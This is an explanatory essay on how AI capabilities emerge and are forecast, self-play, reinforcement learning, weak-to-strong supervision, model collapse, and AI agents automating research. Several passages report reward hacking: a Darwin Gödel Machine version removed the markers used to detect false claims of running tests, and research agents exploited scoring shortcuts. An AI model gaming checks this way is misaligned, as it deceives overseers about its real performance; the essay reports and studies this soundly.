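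The researchers couldn't afford to train large models dozens of times, so they took two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset part of each to random values, and trained them further from 80 random seeds. When 10 per cent of the training mixture was exam questions, the smaller models split into one group that scored near zero on a multiple-choice exam and another that scored 25 per cent or above. The larger models all scored around 25 per cent or better. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the smaller models differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format. The result shows that luck matters in a pretrained language model, but it provides little evidence about luck in harder abilities.

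### Whether this is emergence at all

Krakauer and colleagues object to this use of the word "emergence". David Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell work at the Santa Fe Institute, which specialises in complex systems, a field in which the word has an older meaning. There, a property of a system is emergent if it allows a new and simpler description that leaves out the lower-level details. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of water from its pressure and density without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense can be gradual, and an abrupt change isn't enough to qualify. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until someone writes its last loop, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

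They argue that a jump in a test score can't establish emergence, because the evidence has to come from inside the network. They add that a language model takes in vast amounts of human knowledge, so training may have more or less programmed many of its abilities into it, in which case "learning" would be a better word than "emergence". They also distinguish capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less, so a calculator is very capable but has no intelligence.

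Much of this is about terminology, and accepting all of it would not help a developer predict what the next model will do. But Krakauer and colleagues are right to ask for internal evidence. A model's score can jump because it has learned a general method or because the test questions got into its training data, and these causes imply different things about what it will do next. Studies of induction heads and grokking provide this kind of evidence, but only for simple abilities.

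### Tracing an ability afterwards

Researchers have traced some sudden abilities to parts that existed earlier in the same training run. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on saved copies of language models in which the models learned simple tasks before the composite tasks that use them.

Comparisons between large and small models can mislead, because a small model may have an ability too weak to show up in an ordinary test. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will almost always fail if it gets one attempt, but over 10,000 attempts it will succeed about ten times. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues allowed 10,000 attempts, the success rates of even small models followed a smooth curve. Extra training can also bring out a hidden ability. According to Zhao and colleagues, a 2024 study by Charlie Snell and others found that some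 emergent abilities appear in smaller models if developers train them directly on the task.

These methods suggest that many abilities of large models have precursors in smaller ones. But researchers have traced in detail only copying, clock arithmetic and a few similar skills, in models they could train repeatedly or inspect at every stage. Outsiders can't do either with the leading closed models. It is still an open question whether the ability to write an original proof has equally identifiable parts.

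### Predicting an ability beforehand

Developers can predict a large model's test score fairly well if smaller models trained with the same recipe already score above chance, and if some of those models used at least about a hundredth of the computation planned for the large one.

Training methods seldom stay the same for long. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high the best models score for a given amount of pretraining, then checked the estimates against models released later. On four of six tests, the share of newer models under the estimated limit was within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because later developers got more out of the same computation, so a forecast from 2024 would have been too low even though it was calculated correctly.

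Reinforcement learning is also harder to forecast than pretraining. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed language models the first fifth of a training run, with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. This should be easier than forecasting a large model from small ones. On the loss curves of pretraining and later fine-tuning, the best forecaster cut the error by 66 per cent compared with assuming the curve would stay flat. On the rewards in reinforcement learning, the best forecaster cut it by 43 per cent. None could reliably predict which runs would fail.

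When success depends on the random seed, developers can forecast only a probability of success from a model's size alone, and nobody trains a very expensive model eighty times to measure that probability. If smaller models never succeed at a task, even over thousands of attempts, developers can't extrapolate from their scores. They then have to look for the parts of the ability, and so far researchers have mostly recognised those parts only after seeing the complete ability.

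## How weaker AI systems produce stronger ones

Besides making AI systems larger, developers use existing systems to produce better ones. A system can play against itself, or it can help build another system by labeling training examples, writing training text, proposing changes to the program or assisting with the research. All of these methods need some way to tell better results from worse ones. The most dependable is a verifier, a reliable check that takes little computation and shows whether an output is correct. Examples include the rules of a game, a test suite and a proof checker.

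### Self-play

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, recounts how AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing itself. It started in 2017 with random parameters, so its first moves were practically random. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

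AlphaGo Zero's neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will probably win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to guide a search through about 1,600 possible continuations. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. After the game, training brings the network's guesses closer to the moves the search chose, and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

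AlphaGo Zero learns from a version of itself that has more time to look ahead. DeepMind rated the finished program at 5,185 on the Elo scale with this search and 3,055 without it. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent. The rules of the game determine who won, so the program's own misjudgements can't change the result. The games also provide a useful signal from the start, because even a game between two random players has a winner and the program always faces an opponent of equal strength.

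DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, with 155 wins to 6. Its training required no human games but a lot of computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the training games.

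Self-play teaches a system only about positions that come up in its own games. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a very strong Go program that had learned mainly from self-play. Their program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards. It let KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

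### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

A computer can check a language model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or run its program against a set of tests, which gives a result similar to a win or loss in a game. The developer has the model make perhaps 16 attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones. DeepSeek's model made large gains in school mathematics this way, without worked solutions written by people.

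Unlike an opponent in self-play, a problem doesn't adjust to the learner's level. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a batch of 16 contains no success about 85 per cent of the time:

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85

When every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. The Avida populations rewarded only for the hardest function had the same difficulty. Developers therefore look for problems the model solves some of the time, and move to harder ones as it improves.

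Researchers disagree about how much new ability this training creates. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had many attempts. Their results suggested that training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A month later, researchers at Nvidia reported that a longer and more varied training run had taught a model to solve some puzzles that the original never solved, however many attempts it had.

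Greater reliability is still a gain in capability, because a programmer that succeeds nine times in ten can do work that one succeeding once in twenty can't.

Tests of code and checks of final answers are less reliable than the rules of Go, which determine exactly who won. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and a final answer can be right even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Training rewards whatever passes the check, so a more capable model may get better at exploiting the check's gaps.

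### Students that outperform a weak teacher

Many tasks have no automatic check, so developers have to rely on judgements that contain mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one without inheriting all its errors. They wanted to know how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves.

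They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with many mistakes. They then trained a much larger model on these labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure of success:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

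If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. Adding a training term that favoured GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering only about 10 per cent. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost nothing when the smallest models taught them, but did better when each model taught a slightly larger one.

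Most of the improvement came from the student's pretraining. GPT-4 had already learned a lot about language from human text, and the weak labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use. The experiment therefore shows that a weak teacher can bring out abilities the student already has, but not that it can create new ones. Burns and colleagues warn that the results may be too optimistic, because the training text contained many examples of people doing such tasks well, and a future system would have no examples of superhuman work.

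The student can also learn its teacher's mistakes if it trains too much on the teacher's labels. With unlimited examples and enough training, it would copy the teacher's answers exactly and do no better than the teacher. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often began to fall before it had seen every label once. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also finds that the main limits are the teacher's quality and excessive training on its labels.

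### A chess player better than its examples

A student can also outperform its teachers if it has many of them and they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The records contained only the moves and results, and the models were given no rules or picture of the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

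They did so only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable next token. At the normal setting, the model imitates the whole range of human moves, including blunders. At a very low temperature, it nearly always plays its most probable move, which works like a vote among the players it learned from.

Suppose that three players each choose the better of two moves 70 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

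0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three players are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78 per cent of the time. With eleven such players, the figure rises to 92 per cent. But if all the players make their mistakes in the same positions, the vote is right only 70 per cent of the time, however many take part. Voting can also make a weak group worse. If three independent players each have only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time.

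Real players fall between these cases. Beginners' blunders are fairly scattered, so they partly cancel out, but most beginners also miss the same deep sacrifice. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature helped mainly in a few positions, where it avoided serious errors. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Its training games contained less varied moves, and the researchers suggest that better players' errors are less random.

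*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways a model can surpass its sources. A model can learn chemistry from chemists and law from lawyers, and so know more than any one of them. It can also combine facts that no single source had put together. Neither involves discovering a new skill, and Zhang and colleagues say their chess result is not evidence of such a discovery. AlphaZero could go much further than these chess models because it tested its moves in play and could use the results to correct mistakes that every human player makes.

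### Model collapse

Training each model on the previous model's output can also make each generation worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations.

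They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real articles. When later models were trained without any of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These later models increasingly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would hardly ever have produced.

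Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one article in 1,000 mentions a certain bird, and that each generation writes 1,000 articles. The chance that none of the new articles mentions the bird is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

If that happens, a model trained only on the new articles can't learn about the bird, and neither can any of its successors. Small populations lose rare genes in the same way, through genetic drift.

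The remedy is to keep some of the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10 per cent of it in every generation, performance fell only slightly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when each generation's output was added to the earlier data instead of replacing it.

A simple case shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose that each generation estimates an average from a fixed number of samples, then draws new samples around its estimate. If the new samples replace the old ones, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after 100 generations there is 100 times as much as after one. If the old samples stay, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the data and adds only 1/k² as much error. The total can never exceed

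1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64

times the error of the first generation.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real data is mixed with synthetic data. Researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Some ask whether errors grow without limit, while Dohmatob's group asks whether synthetic data stops a model from improving as its training set grows, and a lineage of models can pass one test and fail the other. In the example above, keeping the old samples prevents a disaster, but later generations are still slightly less accurate than the first.

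### What checking adds to synthetic data

To improve, a lineage of models needs new information about which outputs are good. Developers can have a model write many examples, discard the bad ones and train its successor on the rest. This stays within the limits of information theory because the judgments about which examples are good add new information. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which checked examples were much better training material than unchecked ones, and in some settings better than the whole human-written dataset.

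When a checker filters the synthetic data used to train a model, the checker's own errors can limit the model's improvement. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses this in linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Filtering can improve the model at first by removing noise, but repeated rounds pull the model towards the results the checker favours. If the checker is biased, the gains stop and may reverse.

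A checker can also be accurate but too narrow. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that judge synthetic data only against their own small datasets. A hospital that sees mostly elderly patients might reject realistic records of children because they look unfamiliar. Repeating this selection removes the variety that later generations of models need, which speeds up the collapse it was meant to prevent.

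### Evolutionary search with language models

In ordinary evolutionary search, most random changes to a program break it. A language model can propose sensible changes because it has learned from a lot of human code. It can also change several parts of a program at once, which lets it reach some improvements that random mutation misses because the intermediate steps make the program worse.

In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), people supply a starting program and a second program that scores the results. Gemini models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs each new version and stores the promising ones to change further. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth.

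The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, applies the search to the program that does the searching. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the instructions and tools that let it edit files and run programs. The agent rewrites its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working versions, including many that are not the best, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one. Some ancestors of its best agent scored worse than their own parents, as in Avida.

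| System and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve: multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| AlphaEvolve: spheres known to fit around an equal sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: real software problems solved (a sample of SWE-bench) | 20% | 50% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: exercises solved in several programming languages (Polyglot) | 14% | 31% |

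(The 49 multiplications come from applying Volker Strassen's method of 1969 twice. Other methods need fewer, but don't extend to larger matrices in the same way.)

The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains by improving the tools and working methods around its language model. The model itself stayed the same throughout, and a better one would have had to come from somewhere else. When the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, one version cheated by removing the markers used to detect such claims, which gave it a perfect score.

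AlphaEvolve helped to train its successors. It made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, and DeepMind reported that this cut the total training time by 1 per cent. The saving was small because that calculation was only one part of the training.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several successors. Karpathy's Autoresearch repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and measures the effect. AIDE2, from the company Weco, changes the tools and instructions of an automated experimenter and keeps the changes that do better on separate benchmarks. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a model of about GPT-2's level, and reported that they beat the human record it used for comparison. In every case, people chose a measure of success that a computer could calculate.

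### AI agents as researchers

AI agents are now very good at research that has a score to maximise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a test of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

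People still chose the problem, built the tests and gave each agent a different direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and did worse. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

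The agents also exploited the scoring. On the mathematics test, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using the weak teacher. On the programming test, they worked out which model had probably written each solution and used that model's record to guess whether the solution was right.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents using the newer Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train faults such as flattery and deception out of other models. After about six hours of testing and revising, they beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on average. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a single proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. The comparison shows that rapid trial and error is valuable, but not that the agents had better ideas to begin with.

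Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research that a computer could not score. They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question to each. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions. They clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

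The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors, but they lacked much of what Byrnes calls discernment. They tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, took weak negative results as findings, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults that the human reviewers later did, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats rather than designing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

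Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults. They had not yet tested Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5, so the result may already understate what the best agents can do.

### What the laboratories report

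Most evidence about AI's role inside the leading laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of their figures. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

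These figures measure different things, and none of them is the pace of AI progress. More code may simply mean longer code. A 100-fold increase may start from almost nothing, and it measures how much OpenAI uses its models rather than how much it benefits from them. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools are much better now, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

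Even an accurate fourfold gain in engineering need not double the pace of research. Suppose that engineering takes up 40 per cent of the time needed for a result, and waiting for experiments takes up the rest. Making the engineering four times as fast reduces the total to

0.4 ÷ 4 + 0.6 = 0.7

of what it was, so research goes about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only 1.7 times as fast. This may be why Anthropic, despite its staff's large estimates, reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

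The laboratories have also been adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the global supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Around 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. AI assistance is therefore only one of several possible causes of a laboratory's faster progress. A good test would randomly give some teams more AI assistance while keeping their staff and experimental computing the same.

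### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. This would require better models to make research more productive, that research to make algorithms more efficient, and those algorithms to make the next models more capable. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its three links, and it sustains itself if that product is greater than 1.

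They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that 1 per cent more research effort makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient, because both have grown about threefold a year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient (a factor of e) adds about 6.5 points to the index. If one extra point raises research effort by a fraction u, the condition is

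1 × u × 6.5 > 1

so u has to be more than about 0.15. When one point makes research 15 per cent more productive, the resulting improvement in algorithms adds about one more point, which pays for the next.

To estimate the actual value, they start from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They assume there was no gain when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. The gain per point is therefore

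4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. At that rate, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point, and so on. If more chips raised capability by one point, the feedback would turn it into a little over two and then die out. AI can therefore speed up its own development considerably without setting off an acceleration that sustains itself.

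The estimate could be too high or too low. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, not everything that research requires. But the estimate is an average over 16 points, and the gain per point may have risen recently. If the total gain rose from twofold to fourfold over only the last four points, each of those points would have added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

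Such an acceleration could also be brief or limited to certain tasks. If code already runs at half the speed the chip allows, AI can at most double its speed. Agents may improve whatever they can measure easily, such as training speed, much faster than they improve research judgement or performance in messy jobs. Some better algorithms help mainly when models are large. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the benefit from those algorithms would eventually run out, however many of them AI discovered.
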